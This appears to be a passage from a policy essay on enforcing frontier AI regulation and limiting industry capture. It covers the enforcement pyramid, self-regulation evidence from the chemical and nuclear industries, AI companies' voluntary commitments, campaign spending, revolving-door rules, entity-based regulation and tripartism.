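The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up a step each time the firm fails to cooperate. When the firm puts things right, the regulator moves back down. Persuasion is the first step partly because it costs little. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* also explains, in its account of the pyramid, that people often comply once convinced that a rule is right. A firm that gets a large fine for an honest mistake may hide the next one. If the regulator cannot tell in advance which firms mean well, their responses to persuasion give her some evidence.

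A warning letter costs nothing to ignore, so a firm that does not mean well will respond only to what might follow. Suppose compliance would cost a developer $100 million and suspension would cost it $2 billion. It should obey the letter if it thinks that ignoring it would lead to suspension more than 5% of the time. Suspension is the fifth step, so officials who have sent the letter must decide to escalate three more times. If they go ahead half the time at each decision, the chance of suspension is 12.5%, and the developer obeys the letter. If they go ahead only a third of the time, the chance is 3.7%, and the developer ignores it. (For simplicity, this leaves out the fines along the way.)

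Braithwaite (2014) argues in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* that the tougher a regulator's most severe sanctions are, the more cases it can settle with milder measures, so it rarely has to use the severe ones. But severe sanctions help only if firms believe the regulator would use them. An agency that runs on a developer's model would hurt itself by banning that model. It could more credibly threaten to block the developer's next release while letting existing customers, including itself, keep the current model. Blocking the release would cost the developer future revenue without switching off anything the government uses.

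Rewards have a smaller place in this theory. In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) argues that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation. A company in a competitive market has little control over the price customers will pay, so it earns more by improving its product. But it usually faces only one regulator, and may find it easier to influence that regulator than to improve the product. Offering a reward halfway up the pyramid is also dangerous, because a firm rewarded for ending its resistance has a reason to resist next time. Braithwaite later added a second pyramid, of supports. On his website, he describes industry leaders who take self-regulation "up through new ceilings" and then pull laggards towards their standards.

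Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, points out that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out. It could also be too slow for frontier AI. If each step takes four months, a regulator who starts with persuasion needs 16 months to reach suspension, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The regulator would need short deadlines or the right to skip steps when a model looks dangerous.

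### What happened in other industries

In 1989 the American chemical industry tried regulating itself with almost no threat of punishment. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

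*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. That second result disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they warned against concluding that the programme had made members worse. This stricter test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect. None of their tests found that members improved faster.

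Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same years. Lenox attributed the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Someone who looked only at members could have credited Responsible Care with a large success. By 2002 the programme had a new security code that required outside verification.

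King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up their own safety institute, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

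Nuclear power is the closer comparison for frontier AI because it also had few companies and a product people could not easily do without. The commission could order a shutdown partly because other power stations could replace the lost electricity. A government is in a similar position if it has three good AI suppliers, but not if it has only one. King later wrote that effective self-regulation programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and often have outsiders check compliance (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

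Inspection can also make companies keep voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

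Close inspection helped, but explicit threats did not. A manager facing a threat may promise whatever will make the inspector go away, while one who expects regular visits knows that someone will notice if nothing changes. But the study could not assign threats at random, so plants that volunteered without a threat may have been planning to improve anyway. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

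The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It compared laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of several measures. Neither laws alone nor punishments alone had a significant effect on companies. Regulatory policies did, but not consistently. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals, which the researchers took as support for strategies like responsive regulation.

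This result deserves only moderate confidence. 3ie, an organisation that funds and assesses policy evaluations, rates its confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues as low in its database of research reviews. It gives a high rating to *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same researchers and two others, which covered 106 studies and found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) accepts that the underlying studies had limits for most of the tests, even though the result favours his own theory. Punishments may also look weak because few studies can separate the effect of a fine from that of the inspection that led to it.

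The three studies support the part of the model about detection, and they give reason to doubt that a promise with no outside check will change much. None of them was designed to test what happens when a government depends on the company. The bank rescues of 2008 are better evidence on whether that dependence makes officials less willing to enforce the rules.

### AI companies' promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, including promises to test models before release and protect the trained parameters from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top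 six places, each with at least 60%.

A company with a low score might have broken its promise, or kept it without telling anyone. Unreported compliance is particularly likely for security measures, which companies have good reasons to keep secret. A high score does not prove that the commitments worked, because OpenAI might have tested its models without them. The White House created no way to monitor companies, and the commitments were often too vague to establish what would count as keeping them, so nobody could have enforced them even if they had been legally binding.

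Anthropic's promise to pause was more specific. Its safety policy had committed the company to stop developing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

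A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused alone, a less careful company might take the lead, and the world would be no safer. But a pause hurts a company most when competitors are close behind, and those are the circumstances in which Anthropic no longer promises to pause. California's SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it lets developers change their published policies if they explain why. A legal duty to pause that applied to every developer would address Anthropic's worry about competitors, at least within one country.

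The White House accord of 29 September 2026 went further than the 2023 commitments in some ways. SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to computer systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks it, and a committee of independent board members oversees all three.

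President Trump called this approach "self-policing", Crowell & Moring reported. The accord is voluntary and specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Each can therefore choose its own auditor and help decide what the auditor looks for.

The companies agreed to their first deadlines at a meeting with the White House task force on 3 December. By the end of the month, they are due to hire auditors, form their internal teams and announce how they will put the controls in place. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

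The dates are an improvement on 2023 because journalists can check whether a company has hired an auditor, though they may not be able to check the auditor's findings, which companies have no duty to publish. The accord also shares a weakness with Responsible Care, which specified procedures but not how much pollution to cut. A company could set up all four layers and still release a dangerous model. Unlike the early Responsible Care, the accord includes an outside auditor, but she has no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to turn to if the company ignores her.

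Two existing threats could put some pressure on companies to honor the accord. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments, although Trump can now fire commissioners who pursue a case he dislikes. Congress could also turn the accord into law if companies neglected it. Companies have little reason to expect that soon because Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills, so stricter state laws are the more immediate threat.

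### When does each approach work better?

Penalties are the better choice when officials can detect breaches and the government can replace the firm. A credible threat also costs the government little, because it seldom has to carry it out. By contrast, if five developers each needed a $28 million reward every year, the government would spend $140 million annually on firms that only obeyed the law.

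Rewards work better than penalties when breaches are hard to detect but a firm can easily prove that it has complied. If officials detected only 5% of breaches and were willing to fine the firm for half of those, the expected penalty in the example would be $30 million. A $70 million reward for proof of compliance would then close the gap, if an independent verifier could recognise a false claim. When neither officials nor verifiers can tell good safety work from bad, rewards are as weak as fines.

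Some schemes combine penalties and incentives by reducing fines for firms that report their own breaches. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct violations. A firm has a financial reason to confess only if the reduced fine is less than it expects to pay by staying silent. At a willingness of 0.5, a firm that has broken the rule expects to pay $180 million if it stays silent, so the reduced fine must be below 15% of the maximum. At 0.2, it must be below 6%, or $72 million. Breaking the rule and confessing would then be cheaper than spending $100 million on complying. Officials would still learn of the breach sooner, which could matter more than the money if a model was dangerous.

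Neither a fine nor a modest reward is likely to change a firm's most valuable decisions. If delaying a new model for safety tests would cost a developer $2 billion, it would lose less by releasing the model and paying the $1.2 billion fine, even if punishment were certain. Even with the fine, the government would have to pay the developer at least $800 million to wait, or have the power to block the release.

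A small country has a different problem, because a firm can leave. If a developer earns $60 million a year there and a rule costs $100 million a year to obey, no fine will make it both stay and comply. The country could offer a reward of $40 million a year, just enough to make staying worthwhile. Or it could adopt the same rule as two neighbours of the same size. If obeying the rule in all three countries still cost only $100 million a year, the developer would earn $180 million a year by staying in them, and none of them would need to pay it to stay.

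## Which measures limit the influence itself?

A firm that expects a fine or a reward has a reason to influence the officials who decide on it. Governments can limit this influence with rules on political money, technical information, public purchasing and the jobs officials take after leaving government. Each rule covers one channel, so a firm can shift its effort to another. If a legislature bans gifts, for example, a developer can spend the same money on a policy conference.

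### Political money

American law leaves little room to limit election spending. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot restrict what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates, reasoning that such spending does not corrupt the candidates. A federal appeals court then struck down limits on donations to groups that spend only independently, which made super PACs possible. Congress can still cap donations to candidates, forbid super PACs from coordinating with them and require disclosure, but it could not have capped the $125 million that donors gave to the super PAC Leading the Future.

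AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which hide their donors, before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The report recommends fuller disclosure, stricter rules against coordination and an end to unlimited spending. Ending unlimited spending would take a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Supreme Court. Maine's voters tried to avoid both in 2024 by capping donations to super PACs at $5,000. A federal judge blocked the cap in 2025, and its supporters appealed.

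Disclosure is easier to enact but has gaps. A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that the network Anthropic supports had also received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors. Money can also pass through several committees. The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026) describes how Fairshake sent crypto money to two super PACs, one for each party, whose advertisements never mentioned crypto. In 2022, Arizona voters approved a remedy, which requires groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising in the state to trace large donations to their original source.

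Someone also has to turn the filings into information voters can use. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money* describes a website that the progressive group Demand Progress built from federal records. The site showed Democratic voters that Leading the Future's three largest beneficiaries at the time were all Democrats, but it tracked only that network and left out Public First. Disclosure may even make political spending more intimidating, since the campaign against Alex Bores could frighten other legislators only if they knew who had paid for it and why.

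Public funding helps candidates reply to super PAC advertising. New York City matches small donations to candidates for city office eight to one, so $100,000 in donations becomes $900,000. Al Olszewski had no such help in a Montana congressional primary, which he lost by 30 points after an AI super PAC spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. A super PAC can respond to public funding by spending more, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a state may not give a candidate extra public money in response to that spending.

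Lobbying rules mostly rely on disclosure too. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, although one considered the federal lobbying law effective because officials enforce it strictly. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules on contact between officials and industry, and draw lessons from the campaign against tobacco. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and to do so openly. AI regulators could not limit contact that much, because they need technical information from developers. They could still publish a record of each meeting and of what the company asked for.

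### Officials' next jobs

American federal law does not stop an official from joining a company that she regulated. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, the law bars her from representing clients in matters she handled in office, imposes cooling-off periods on senior officials and makes her step aside from some decisions while she negotiates for a job. A cooling-off period of a year or two may reduce the value of her connections, according to a Cato Institute brief. But a former official who may not contact her old agency can usually still tell her new colleagues whom to call and what to say.

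Some officials arrange their careers to avoid the limits, some of which apply only above a set base salary. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found an unusually large number earning just below that salary, especially at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some had apparently given up higher pay to protect their chances of an industry job. A rule based on an official's duties would be harder to avoid than one based on salary.

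The same researchers warn in ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) that a stricter rule could also keep good people out of government. This is a serious risk for an AI agency, which has to recruit engineers whom developers would pay far more. An engineer with no wish to lobby loses little if she may not contact her old agency for a year, but she loses a year of industry pay if she may not work for any developer.

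Waiting periods can also come too late. In American agricultural biotechnology, companies got faster approval for new crops only in the period immediately before a regulator left to become their in-house lobbyist, according to *Caught in the Revolving Door*. A waiting period starts after that favour, though it may discourage it by making the future job less valuable. The duty to step aside during job talks applies early enough, unless the two sides wait to discuss the job openly until the approval is complete.

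Such laws have a discouraging record in the electricity industry. American states introduced them for utility regulators and other officials at different times, so researchers can compare prices with and without them. Industrial customers paid less for a while, but prices for households and commercial customers did not change.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) found much shorter cooling-off periods for people who left Congress or the Federal Reserve than for those who left the Justice Department or the Securities and Exchange Commission, and argues against a single rule for everyone. A short cooling-off period for congressional staff is a particular weakness while Congress is still writing the main AI law.

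Governments can also make officials less eager to leave. Albino and colleagues recommend lifelong careers in regulation, because an official who expects to stay gains less by pleasing a future employer. Wei and colleagues suggest better pay and training. One of their experts thought ethics officers reviewed AI jobs less rigorously than jobs in older industries because they did not understand what people at AI companies do.

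### Information from outside the firms

A legislator told that safety tests take three months can challenge the figure if government engineers have run similar tests. Wei and colleagues therefore want full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal guidance on AI risks. The engineers would be expensive, and any who left for a developer would take their knowledge of the government's methods with them.

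Evaluators would also need access to the models. Even where the law obliges a firm to cooperate, as in the EU, the firm can answer slowly or supply a better version of the model than it sells. Evaluators who worked inside the firm would be harder to mislead, but they might come to share its outlook. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long each one stays.

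Audits need fewer public employees, but they inform the regulator only if it receives the full report. If the auditor reports only to the developer, the developer still chooses which findings the regulator sees.

Earlier consultation would also help, though it would slow rule-making. One of Wei's experts thought the stage before officials publish a draft might be the most important, because it fixes the shape of the law. Tran and colleagues found research in comments from universities and civil society groups, but that research often arrives after an agency has chosen its approach.

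### Regulating the firm instead of the model

The more technical a legal definition is, the more a firm gains from knowing the technology better than officials do. Many frontier AI laws use a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that such a threshold leaves open. Should it count computing power used to generate training data or for failed training runs? If a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, should the law also cover smaller models that use that design? Each answer can decide whether a model falls under the law, and a developer will usually know before officials do which answer suits it.

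Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers instead. In their example, it covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. Companies would report at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. The law could also cover risks that do not come from a particular model, such as poor vetting of employees or the theft of a secret algorithm. It could require anything from simple disclosure to a risk officer, independent audits or the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

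This threshold would have covered OpenAI in 2024, when it released o1-mini. That model outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

A developer could try to stay below the spending limit by dividing its research among several companies. Banking law deals with this tactic by grouping companies under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a split to be obvious in an industry with so few developers. They have no good answer for a dangerous model from a company that spends less than the limit. Lobbyists would also fight over where to set the limit, but voters can follow an argument about $1 billion or $10 billion more easily than one about failed training runs.

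Regulating only a few firms creates a different risk of capture. A study of 96 Australian regulators, discussed in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation*, found that agencies were less likely to prosecute when they supervised few companies in a single industry and kept sending the same inspectors. Such familiarity can produce honest cooperation as well as capture, and a low number of prosecutions could result from either.

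### Reducing dependence on a supplier

Lobbying rules cannot remove an official's fear of losing a service. In the earlier example, a benefits agency that lost its supplier, Arden, would pay $15 million to switch and an extra $5 million a year for the replacement. If the contract required Arden to hand over all data and settings in a standard format, the cost of switching might fall to $3 million. The agency would then lose $8 million in the first year, less than the $10 million in profit Arden would give up by leaving.

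The EU's Data Act similarly obliges cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. A provider can still make its most useful features work only on its own systems. Agencies can prepare for this by keeping a second supplier in regular use. If a competitor that charges $25 million for the whole job handled a tenth of the claims, the agency would pay it $2.5 million for work that Arden would do for $2 million. The agency would also have to pay to run two systems.

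Public data centres would let officials and universities run open-weight models without asking a cloud company for capacity, but the centres would still depend on chip makers. The American pilot of a national AI research resource, which started in 2024, relied partly on contributions from Nvidia and Microsoft.

Competition authorities can preserve alternative suppliers by blocking mergers or by stopping a cloud company from favouring a developer it has invested in. Their cases can take a decade, as Google's did. More competition may also push developers to release models sooner, so a government that gains more suppliers may need stricter safety rules.

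### Giving a third party the regulator's powers

Agencies often move inspectors around to prevent capture, but an inspector who never returns to a firm has little chance to build trust there. Ayres and Braithwaite looked for a way to keep the trust and still prevent capture. Their solution, which they set out in *Tripartism* (1991), gives a public-interest group three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator has
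- to take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate
- to sue or prosecute the firm on the same terms as the regulator.

In a factory, for example, elected union representatives would accompany the government's safety inspector, receive her report and prosecute the company if the inspector did not. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that most Australian states were making similar reforms to workplace safety.

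The right to sue matters most when officials are reluctant to enforce the law. In the earlier model of a highly dependent government, officials impose the fine for only 20% of the breaches they prove, and the expected penalty of $72 million is too little to make a firm spend $100 million on compliance. If a group with the same information would independently bring a case with probability v, the chance that someone acts is

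1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − v)

At v = 10%, that chance is 28% and the expected penalty is just over $100 million, so the firm complies. At v = 40%, the expected penalty is about $187 million. The group therefore does not have to be very active, but it must be independent of the firm and the officials.

American law makes this harder, because a federal court normally hears a case only if the person suing has suffered an injury. The False Claims Act avoids the problem by letting private citizens sue on the government's behalf when someone defrauds it, in return for a share of the money recovered.

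A firm can also try to capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that several groups should compete for the role and that all their members should have access to the information. A group that was lenient with a firm could then lose its place. They would also accept groups with a private interest, such as car rental companies that want reliable cars. A reply, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their plan is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite described the case for tripartism as purely theoretical.

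The objection is strong for frontier AI, because the firms and their investors fund some of the groups that would want the role. If Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund, could see OpenAI's confidential files and sue OpenAI, OpenAI would have good reason to suspect the group of acting for a competitor. Record companies would be more independent, but they would care about copyright and not about whether a model helps hackers. Kingsford-Smith, a legal scholar, studied financial advice, which has no obvious public-interest group, and argued that industry associations can promote the public interest. But AI trade associations have opposed too many safety bills to be a convincing choice.

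Public money would make the groups less dependent on donors. Ayres and Braithwaite mention a proposal to give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group she trusts. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a regulator's files might contain details of how to steal a model or remove its safeguards. Only a few vetted employees of a group could safely read them, so the group's other members could not check whether those employees had been too lenient.

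Some regulators already use a milder version. The safeguards that Carpenter and Moss collected in a chapter published by the Tobin Project include consumer programmes attached to regulators and comments by state officials on federal rules. Neither lets outsiders bring a case that the regulator has dropped.

### Independence from ministers and from firms

A regulator may need protection from her own government as well as from the firms. Most of these measures offer little of it.

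| Measure | Does it protect a regulator from her own government? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of lobbying | Only if she must also publish requests from ministers or the White House |
| Waiting periods | No. Her superiors can still dismiss her. |
| Public technical staff | Partly. Published test results are hard to suppress, but legislators can cut the staff. |
| Compulsory access to models | No. A government could also misuse it to harass a firm it dislikes. |
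| Entity-based regulation | No. With so few firms, a president can easily single one out for favour or punishment. |
| Several suppliers | No. They also make it cheaper for a government to punish one of them. |
| Tripartism | Partly. A group can sue after a minister stops the regulator, unless the government also controls its funding. |

Protecting a regulator from ministers can leave her more exposed to industry. Suppose a firm wants her to drop a case. As in the earlier example, dropping it would cost her the equivalent of $60,000, and being fired would cost her $40,000.

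| Her position | Smallest reward that would make her drop the case |
|---|---|
| Ministers cannot dismiss her | $60,000 |
| Ministers can dismiss her and want the case to continue | $100,000 |
| Ministers can dismiss her and want the case dropped | $20,000 |

If the firm can offer a future job worth $80,000 to the official, the independent official drops the case, and only the official whose ministers want the case to continue resists. If staff rules reduce the value of that job to $40,000, the independent official resists too, and only the official whose ministers side with the firm gives in. Independence from ministers is therefore safer once the government has limited what firms can offer. Albino and colleagues argue that political isolation does not address the main causes of capture, which are regulators' contact with firms and the large profits at stake.

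EU law requires Ireland's privacy regulator to act independently, which strongly protects it from ministers. But ministers still choose its leaders, and in 2025 they appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as a commissioner. Her background does not prove she will be lenient, but if she were, ministers could not simply overrule her.

British ministers have more control over the Competition and Markets Authority. In January 2025, when they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, they replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Political control can also work against an industry. Within weeks of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Secretary ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service. Some of the agency's staff had accepted gifts from oil companies while his department was in charge of it.

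An agency's funding involves the same conflict. If legislators set its budget each year, they can cut the budget after a decision they dislike. An agency funded by fees may try to please the firms that pay them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from lenders that could choose another regulator, and the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007. A compulsory levy on every frontier developer, at a rate fixed in law, would give the agency less reason to please legislators or firms, although Congress could still change the rate.

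After Trump v. Slaughter, Congress cannot protect the heads of most agencies from being fired by the president. It could instead let state attorneys general enforce a federal AI law, as it does with the law on children's online privacy. A president who wanted to stop a case would then have to persuade officials he cannot fire. But most attorneys general are elected, so AI super PACs could spend against them.
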